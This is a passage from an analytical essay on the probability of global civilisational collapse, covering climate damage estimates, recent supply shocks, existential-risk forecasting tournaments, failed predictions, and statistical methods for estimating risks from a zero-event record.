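Burgess and colleagues regard warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 as a plausible high-end range. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries kept their pledges. Most scientists no longer expect the 4 to 5 °C that many older studies assumed.

The climate might still respond more strongly than expected. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. If the true figure is 4 °C instead of the central estimate of 3 °C, an emissions path expected to cause 2.8 °C of warming would cause roughly 3.7 °C by simple proportion. The increase by 2100 would be somewhat smaller, because the oceans take centuries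 to warm fully. Abrupt changes add to the uncertainty. For example, if the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards shut down, northern Europe would cool and tropical rains would shift, but scientists disagree about how likely this is in the coming decades.

#### How much damage it could do

Burgess and colleagues cite estimates that warming in the range they consider would cost between 2 and 15 per cent of world output in 2100. They add that income per person would still more than double in most countries, even if growth were slow. If output per person grew by 1.5 per cent a year for 75 years, it would triple. A 15 per cent loss would reduce that to 2.6 times today's level, equivalent to growth of about 1.3 per cent a year.

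Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) find much larger losses. They estimate that each degree of warming lowers world output by 12 per cent, and that continued warming could leave it more than 50 per cent lower by 2100 than it would have been without that warming. Even that enormous loss would probably not be a collapse by the threshold used here, because an economy that would otherwise have tripled would still be 1.5 times as large as today's after losing half.

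Estimates of the economic losses from climate change are fragile. In December 2025 *Nature* withdrew a widely quoted study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it. Without Uzbekistan's data, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Estimates based on past variations in temperature also can't include events that have not happened, such as a war over water between nuclear powers. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, therefore regard economic models as a poor guide to the worst cases.

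Their reply offers a rough calculation instead. Disaster could arise from emissions, the climate's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies or the way people react. If each of these five has a 99 per cent chance of turning out safely, the chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. But this counts trouble in any one of the five as a catastrophe. High emissions do not by themselves kill a large share of humanity. The climate also has to respond strongly, harvests have to fail and governments have to handle it badly. If a catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so independently, the chance is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 per cent. Both numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the inputs and all five are linked. The same evidence can evidently support estimates more than twenty times apart,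 depending on whether the dangers are alternatives or steps.

#### Local collapse, the broken world and global collapse

Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, describe three levels of severity. In a local collapse, one vulnerable place loses the ability to provide security, food and water while others adapt. In what they call the broken world, this happens to many cities and some whole countries, and the remaining governments struggle with shortages. In a global collapse, people abandon nearly all large cities, no working nation states remain and the population falls sharply. They expect that a global collapse would take a century or more.

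Their example of a local collapse is Syria, where a severe drought preceded the civil war that began in 2011. Climate models suggest that warming made such a drought more than twice as likely. Steel and colleagues accept that political conflict and bad government also mattered, and some scholars doubt that the drought contributed much, since other countries in the region had dry years without a war. More than 6 million Syrians fled abroad, and many of them would have had nowhere to go if Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan had been collapsing too.

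Few earlier societies fell because of climate alone. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* and also describe successes, such as the Sri Lankan reservoirs that have supplied farmers for 2,000 years. Steel and colleagues recommend studying adaptation alongside collapse, which most work on the subject has not done. Tokyo and some other coastal cities, for instance, have sunk by several metres because people pumped out groundwater, and their residents built sea walls and stayed.

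Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023) later called global collapse from climate change this century a "non-negligible risk" in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, without giving a probability. That seems fair given how vague their threshold for collapse is. At 2 to 3 °C of warming, local collapses in hot, poor and badly governed places are much more plausible than a global one. Warming would add to global risk mainly by making harvest failures and political crises more common, and so more likely to coincide with a war or a pandemic.

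### How recent shocks spread

#### Covid-19 and supply chains

The pandemic disrupted production in nearly every country within a few months. The cost of shipping a container rose roughly sevenfold by September 2021, as households bought more goods and ports fell behind. Carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips in early 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics firms. When demand for cars returned, there were too few chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. A single missing chip could hold up a whole car, much as a node in some networks fails when it loses the node it depends on.

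Some 80 countries and territories restricted exports of medical goods early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but world trade in those goods grew by 16 per cent in 2020, according to the World Trade Organization. The supply chains that spread shortages also delivered vaccines, the main remedy. Pfizer's vaccine needed 280 components from 19 countries, so a less connected world would have had more trouble making it.

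#### The Iberian blackout

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Several power plants in southern Spain had disconnected, and the voltage on the grid rose, which made other plants switch off to prevent damage. In five seconds, Spain lost generation equal to about 60 per cent of its demand. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out. Several people died, some because medical equipment at home had no power.

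Engineers restored the grids by early the next morning. Automatic equipment had cut the lines to France within seconds, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. Operators then reconnected the lines and used French and Moroccan electricity and hydroelectric dams to restart the system. A link that people can cut in an emergency and then restore is much safer than the permanent dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. But the restart relied on neighbours that still had power, and a blackout across the whole continent would have taken much longer to repair.

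#### The Gulf war of 2026

The largest recent test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the strait. The International Energy Agency, which coordinates the oil reserves of its 32 member countries, reports in *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) that this flow fell from about 20 million barrels a day to 2.7 million.

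In April the agency's head, Fatih Birol, estimated that the world was losing about 13 million barrels of oil a day, compared with 5 million in each of the two oil shocks of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026). The world uses nearly twice as much oil now, so the difference is smaller as a share of consumption, at about 12 per cent in 2026 compared with 9 per cent in 1973.

Prices more than doubled, to a record $144 a barrel, but the shortage that reached consumers was much smaller than the loss at the strait. World demand fell by about 5 million barrels a day. Owners of stored oil released about 4 million, Saudi Arabia sent an extra 3 million through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and American exports reached a record. China cut its imports by 40 per cent, helped by oil it had stored beforehand. IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels of emergency stocks, which would have covered the full loss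 of 17.3 million barrels a day at the strait for only 23 days.

This is strong evidence that links can bring help. Producers on other continents increased their exports within weeks because ships, refineries and buyers already connected them to Asia. The timing was also somewhat lucky. For a year before the war, the world had been producing more oil than it used, and storage was unusually full. The same blockade would have done far more damage in a tight market.

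The recovery has been slower than the early response suggested. Fighting resumed in September after a truce. IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* puts Gulf crude exports in October at more than 80 per cent of their pre-war level, but exports of refined products at about half. It puts gas prices in Europe and Asia at about 2.5 times their 2025 average. More than 30 per cent of the world's trade in urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait. Farmers who can't afford fertiliser grow less the following season, so the effect on food may not be visible until 2027.

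World output has not come close to collapsing. Birol said in November that the world economy had shown "considerable resilience", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever*. But his agency warned that the buffers were running down and that consumers were increasingly absorbing the shock through high prices. Europe entered the winter with less gas in storage than at any time in more than a decade.

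## Checking forecasts of collapse against their record

The world has never had a global collapse, so any probability of one rests on judgement rather than a count of past cases. Published figures for this century range from about 1 per cent to more than a third. These figures describe different events over different periods, although people often compare them as rival answers to one question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

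The most careful attempt to collect such numbers ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, who had proved accurate on questions up to about two years ahead, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages and treats the results as the best estimates available, without assuming that they are right. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group and asked everyone to forecast again. Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so much of the prize money went to persuasive arguments, accuracy on nearer events and good guesses about other people's forecasts.

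According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. Catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. Experts gave it a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.38 per cent.

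Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their answers for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

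The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and noticed no opponent with much expertise in machine learning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The sample of experts was also skewed, as about 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

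The institute held a more focused debate on AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 11 people on each side. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments that guests on a popular podcast made about AI. Optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disagreed on present facts. They mostly disagreed on what causes what and what will happen next, so evidence about the present will settle less of the dispute than one might hope.

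Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did agree on the risk to food. According to a summary Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, both gave about a 6 per cent chance that world crop output will fall by at least 70 per cent within three years at some point before 2100. Most thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. A loss that large would probably kill far more than a tenth of humanity, so it may account for much of the superforecasters' 9 per cent. The experts' extra 11 points presumably came mostly from AI and engineered disease. This is a rough reading, because medians from separate questions don't add up exactly.

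### Other published estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defines this as any permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including extinction, a collapse with no recovery and an inescapable tyranny. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) describes Ord's figure as the chance of extinction alone.

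Ord put the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He said any of these could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too precise, since the true risk from some sources could be orders of magnitude lower. Ord's nuclear figure is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent for extinction, but his pandemic figure is more than 300 times their 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens. The difference in definitions is far too small to explain the pandemic gap.

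Four years later, in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, because emissions were coming under better control and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

Metaculus users were much more pessimistic than the superforecasters about an almost identical catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten reports that the users' estimate was 30 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 38 per cent a year later, and suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks. This selection effect is probably even stronger among people who work on these dangers. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent.

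| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 20% |
| Metaculus users, 2022 and 2023 | Almost the same | By 2100 | 30%, then 38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 6% |
| Ord, 2020 | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | 100 years | 17% |
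| Attendees at the 2026 meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% |

None of these is exactly the chance of collapse. The first five rows would not count an economic decline that halved world output over thirty years without mass death, and the first three would count a pandemic that killed 11 per cent of humanity even if the survivors had restored output within a decade.

The headline of a *New York Times* review attached a one-in-three chance to Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*. Kemp's argument about inequality and coercion doesn't by itself produce a probability, so the figure can be compared with the others only once its event, threshold and date are specified.

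### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower, when the question asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Experts and superforecasters are used to probabilities and would probably shift much less, but nobody tested this in the tournament. Even a tenfold shift would be as large as many of the disagreements people argue about.

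Some answers also contradict one another. The surveyed graduates expected humanity to die out around 2500, but they expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach 9 billion births in about 69 years, around 2092.

Skilled forecasters may have a milder version of the same problem. In a later study by the institute, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance by 2100 would be

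1 − 0.99^(76/21) = 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. The tournament's superforecasters had given 4 per cent by 2100 for a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people. They were a different panel, and the yearly risk might rise, but people seem to respond to the word "catastrophe" more than to the number of deaths that defines it.

### Predictions of collapse

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is the best-known failed forecast. Ehrlich, a biologist, wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever anyone did. Famines killed at most several million in that decade. Ehrlich badly underestimated how fast farmers could raise yields. India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972, largely because of new varieties, irrigation and fertiliser. In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book as a warning that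 had helped to prompt action, and called it too optimistic about the long run.

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that it would. Ehrlich chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 of each. If their total price after inflation had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. In 1990 the $1,000 of metal was worth about $424 after inflation, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

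The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated it for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices depend on recessions and new mines as well as scarcity, and are a poor measure of famine. Simon later turned down a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide, because they didn't measure human welfare directly.

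*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to check. Its computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, resources become scarcer and industry spends more of its capital extracting them, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, then food and health services decline, and population falls some decades into the twenty-first century. The book did not predict ruin by 2000, though critics often say it did.

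Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with data on ten variables. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which technology prevents a collapse but growth still stops. News reports announced that the world was on course for the first. But the scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, so a close fit to earlier decades is evidence for both and doesn't show which is right. Nebel and colleagues (2023) re-estimated the model's parameters from recent data and still found a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Their version still treats the whole world as one economy with one stock of resources, which leaves out much of the substitution that proved Ehrlich wrong, but its turning point is close enough to test by the mid-2030s.

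Jem Bendell, who taught sustainability at the University of Cumbria, went further in *Deep Adaptation* (2018). He wrote that he had chosen to read the climate evidence as pointing to "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", and urged people to prepare. When a journal's reviewers asked for major changes, he published the paper online instead. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) argued that the paper misread the science, especially on the danger of runaway warming from Arctic methane, and Bendell revised it that year. Its central claim can't be scored because it gives no firm date and no threshold for what counts as collapse. If the ruin of a few fragile countries is enough, some version of it will almost certainly come true.

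### Predictions of continuity

Investors saw little danger in the summer of 1914. Niall Ferguson (2006) found that the prices of the great powers' bonds barely reflected the threat of a general war until the last week of July, a month after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The war killed around ten million soldiers, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had all fallen by 1922. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that a great war would not pay, not that it could not happen, so the book is a less fair example of complacency, though people often cite it as one. The banker Jan Bloch had warned in 1898 that such a war would end in deadlock and revolution.

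Few Western specialists expected the Soviet Union to break up as it did. In a March 1991 referendum, which six of the fifteen republics boycotted, 76 per cent of voters chose to keep the union, but it had dissolved by the end of December. The dissident Andrei Amalrik had predicted its end in a 1970 essay, but he expected it to come in the early 1980s through a war with China. The economist Timur Kuran (1991) explained why such events surprise people. Under a repressive government, citizens hide their discontent, so neither officials nor neighbours know how many would join a protest. This lack of information can make a state look more stable than it is. In one poll after the fall of the Berlin Wall, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

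Forecasters before the 2008 financial crisis had far better data. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, head of the American central bank, said that the trouble in risky home loans seemed likely to be contained. In July 2008 the International Monetary Fund was still predicting that the world economy would grow by 3.9 per cent in 2009, but it shrank. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) found that such misses are common. Of 153 recessions in 63 countries, economists' consensus had predicted only five by April of the year before.

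The comparison between these two lists is biased, since people remember spectacular mistakes and forget dull successes. Forecasts of global collapse have failed so far, while the failed forecasts of continuity missed wars, recessions and the ends of particular states. But survivorship bias also affects the comparison, because if a forecast of global collapse had come true, there might be nobody left to record it.

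### Why short-term skill may not carry over

The tournament's first results allow a more systematic test. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

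Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Across four such measures, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

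The experts had a better record on AI progress and also feared AI more, but accuracy on the short-term questions had no significant correlation with forecasters' views of the risks by 2100. Faster progress also needn't mean much more danger. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 raised their median estimate of AI-driven extinction only to 1 per cent, a third of the experts' figure.

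*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons why skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by seeing their mistakes, but they won't learn the answer to a question about 2100 in time to improve from it. They may also learn habits that suit only short periods, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 proposal by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, had suggested new kinds of tournament for this reason.

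Rare events are also hard to score. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1 per cent. Someone who always says "never" can expect a score of

0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0² = 0.0100

and someone who correctly says 1 per cent can expect

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

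A forecaster can therefore ignore disasters entirely and lose almost nothing. Waiting until 2100 would not settle the tournament's main dispute either. The superforecasters gave a 91 per cent chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the experts gave 80 per cent. If none happens, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right only to 53 per cent (0.91/(0.91 + 0.80)).

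### What AI forecasters add

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for different questions. *The copier line* reports that the systems could see market prices for some questions, and that none of 527 entrants demonstrably beat the price it was shown. Some of the systems' skill may therefore come from the human forecasts reflected in those prices.

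Contests on new questions give similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandoned an earlier view that AI couldn't compete with the best people. Professionals and the best bots tied as teams in the summer comparison, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. All of this evidence concerns the near future. Metaculus, for example, scored its spring contest on 297 questions about events between January and May.

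AI forecasters could help with rare events by answering far more questions than people can. To check whether events rated at 1 in 1,000 really happen that often, a researcher would need about 10,000 such forecasts, of which about ten should come true if the rating is accurate. Software could produce that many, though no human panel will. Testing a system on past centuries is less promising, because it has usually read about what happened. It would have to forecast the events of 1914 using only text written before that year, and a good result would still cover only kinds of disasters that have already happened.

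## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Nobody has shown that they can forecast 75 years ahead, so any estimate of the chance of global collapse has to combine evidence that covers only parts of the question. Writing the estimate as a short calculation lets a critic change one input and see how much the answer moves. Every input in the four steps below is illustrative.

### Step 1: Fix the event and the period

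This section estimates the probability that world output falls by more than half for over a decade, starting within the next 75 years. This is the economic part of Bostrom's threshold. Mass death without such a fall, and gradual disempowerment, need separate estimates, because adding them to the final figure would change the event being estimated.

### Step 2: Find a starting rate

World output has not come close to halving in about 225 years of industrial growth. The lifespans of states can't replace this record, since most states ended while others carried on. The risk of such a fall could still be above zero, and statisticians have several ways to estimate a rate from a count of zero.

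The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession. After s events in n trials, it puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a trial lasts 75 years, the record holds three trials without an event, and the chance for the next one is 1/5, or 20 per cent. If a trial lasts one year, applying the rule 75 times in a row gives 24.9 per cent. The length of a trial is arbitrary, so it should not affect the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, solve this by letting the trials become infinitely short. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is then

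1 − 1/(1 + t/T) = 1 − 1/(1 + 75/225) = 0.25

This is probably too high. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, the rule gives the event a 50 per cent chance of happening in the first trial. Someone who applied it to one-year trials starting in 1800 would have estimated a 50 per cent chance that world output would halve within a year.

The result depends heavily on the prior, meaning what someone believes about the rate before looking at the record. Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low rates and gives

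1 − 1/√(1 + 75/225) = 0.13

Both priors are meant to be neutral, but one gives a risk estimate almost twice as high as the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that such differences are typical when the count is zero, and recommend choosing a prior based on what is known about the risk.

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n as an upper limit on the risk after n operations without harm. For 225 years, that is 1.3 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over 75 years. An upper limit is too high to use as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5n) instead, which gives 12 per cent over 75 years.

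Using the upper limit to be on the safe side can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent using the upper limit for the test's false-positive rate and 5.3 per cent using their best estimate, so the cautious figure made her illness look less likely. Exaggerating the risk of collapse could do similar harm by making a sea wall built to last a century look like a waste of money.

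A longer record lowers the estimate a great deal.

| Record without such an event | Laplace (time-invariant) | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years, since 1945 | 48% | 28% |
| 225 years, since about 1800 | 25% | 13% |
| 2,000 years | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 years, since early farming | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Figures for world output before 1800 are very rough, but historians know of no disaster that halved it. Most years in the longer records are unlike the present. In the year 1000, no war could reach every continent, and few people ate food from far away. The 225-year record is more relevant but short. As a compromise, step 4 uses 5 per cent, which is about 2.7 times smaller than Jeffreys's figure for 225 years and 2.7 times larger than his figure for 2,000 years.

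### Step 3: Ask what survival proves

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk had been h, the chance of that would be (1 − h)^81, which drops to one in twenty when

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 0.036

By the usual 5 per cent standard, the 81 quiet years therefore rule out an average risk above about 3.6 per cent a year. They don't rule out 1 per cent, roughly the average Rodriguez reached in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, because at that risk the chance of 81 quiet years would still be 44 per cent (0.99^81).

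Surviving since 1945 is modest evidence that the yearly risk is low. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought a yearly risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent equally likely. The lower risk gives a 92 per cent chance of 81 safe years, about twice the chance under the higher risk, so that person should now be about 68 per cent confident in the lower one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise concludes that past cases provide little direct evidence for estimating the probability.

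People have read too much into quiet periods before. In 1858, after Europe's great powers had spent most of four decades at peace, the historian Henry Buckle wrote that war was obviously in steady decline, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). The peace since 1945 may be equally weak evidence of a decline. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars that broke out at a constant rate, with sizes drawn from the historical record. Most simulations contained a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003. In the same model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent a century, or 34 per cent over 75 years (1 − 0.57^0.75).

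Not every nuclear war would halve world output. If one in ten did, and nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of a collapse from nuclear war within 75 years would be about 7 per cent (1 − 0.999^75). That alone is more than the 5 per cent from step 2, which is a good reason to consider a second model.

### Step 4: Mix two models

In the first model the future resembles the past, and the risk over 75 years is 5 per cent. In the second, technology has changed the risk and it is now 40 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year. If the first model has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the second 30 per cent, the total is

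0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.035 + 0.12 = 0.155

or 15.5 per cent. Of those 15.5 points, 12 come from the model that is probably wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the same formula to criticise reassuring calculations in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws that common are believable, since even hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

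Halving the 5 per cent risk in the first model lowers the total only from 15.5 to 13.75 per cent. The total depends mainly on the weight given to the second model and the risk within it.

| Weight on the second model | Total if its risk is 15% | If 40% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 8% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 11% | 26% | 50% |

Much of the argument over the weight concerns whether the present is unusual. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that scientific discovery had brought humanity to "the hinge of history", its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, replies that if civilisation may last for thousands of centuries, any given century is very unlikely to be the most influential, so it takes strong evidence to show that this one is. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects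 that MacAskill's definition of "influential" is ambiguous. The second model requires only that the next 75 years be more dangerous than the last 225, which is a weaker claim than Parfit's. Nuclear weapons, which did not exist for most of those 225 years, already make it plausible.

The risk inside the second model is just as hard to estimate. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways people might survive. AI might never become powerful enough, governments might ban it first, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an 80 per cent chance of failing, given that those before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.8^4, or 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 6 per cent. Changing the judgement on all four from "probably won't work" to "might not work" therefore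 cuts the estimate by a factor of more than six.

The total of 15.5 per cent lies between the superforecasters' 9 per cent and the experts' 20 per cent for a global catastrophe by 2100. This does not confirm the estimate, because the forecasts are for a different event and slightly different inputs would have put the total outside that range.

### Common errors

Overlapping evidence is easy to count twice. The 30 per cent weight presumably reflects what experts say about AI and engineered disease, so averaging the result with the experts' own 20 per cent would use their opinion twice. The years since 1945 without a collapse can also be counted twice, which would make the estimate too low. If technology had raised the risk to the second model's level in 1945, the chance of no collapse so far would be 58 per cent, compared with 95 per cent under the first model. For someone who chose the 30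 per cent weight without considering those years, taking them into account lowers the weight to about 21 per cent and the total to 12 per cent. The weight stays at 30 per cent for someone who had already considered them, or who thinks the danger comes mainly from technologies only a few years old.

An analyst can get almost any starting rate by picking a convenient reference class. The rates in the step 2 table range from 0.4 to 48 per cent, and there is a plausible argument for using each one. It helps to choose the class before calculating the estimate, and to publish the results for the classes not chosen.

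Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture, and so more persuasive, but also less likely. Suppose that AI breaks the encryption banks use, payments stop, food deliveries fail, governments lose control, and nobody restores order for ten years. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 3 per cent chance. Stories of adaptation have the same weakness because they also require several things to happen. After a failed harvest, for example, farmers must switch crops, exporters must keep trading and governments must ration fairly.

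### The anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias could undermine this method, because nobody could look back on a record that included human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record understates the risk of the worst events. Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption with a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and only a 10 per cent chance of leaving human survivors. In 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in 5 of the other 50. Of the 55 histories with survivors, 5 include an eruption, or 9 per cent, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate survivors would observe. The gap grows as the event gets deadlier, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, they think the record deserves no confidence. They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and exploding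 stars.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out the evidence that survival provides. Survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would normally produce, but long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

A hypothetical set of planets illustrates the cancellation. On 10,000 of them, an eruption has a 1 in 2 chance in each period, and on another 10,000 the chance is 1 in 11. On both kinds, life survives one eruption in ten. After 11 periods, about 386 of the safer planets and about 5 of the dangerous ones have inhabitants who find exactly one eruption in their past. Almost none of the dangerous planets lasted long enough to produce such a record. An inhabitant who sees one eruption in 11 periods should therefore trust the record and estimate the chance at about 1 in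 11 per period.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so it can count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. A human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. Thomas accepts that this step depends on the disputed question of whether learning who you are can tell you anything about how the world works. Still, the reply looks stronger than the original argument, because the 5.5 comes from ignoring how rarely dangerous planets survive.

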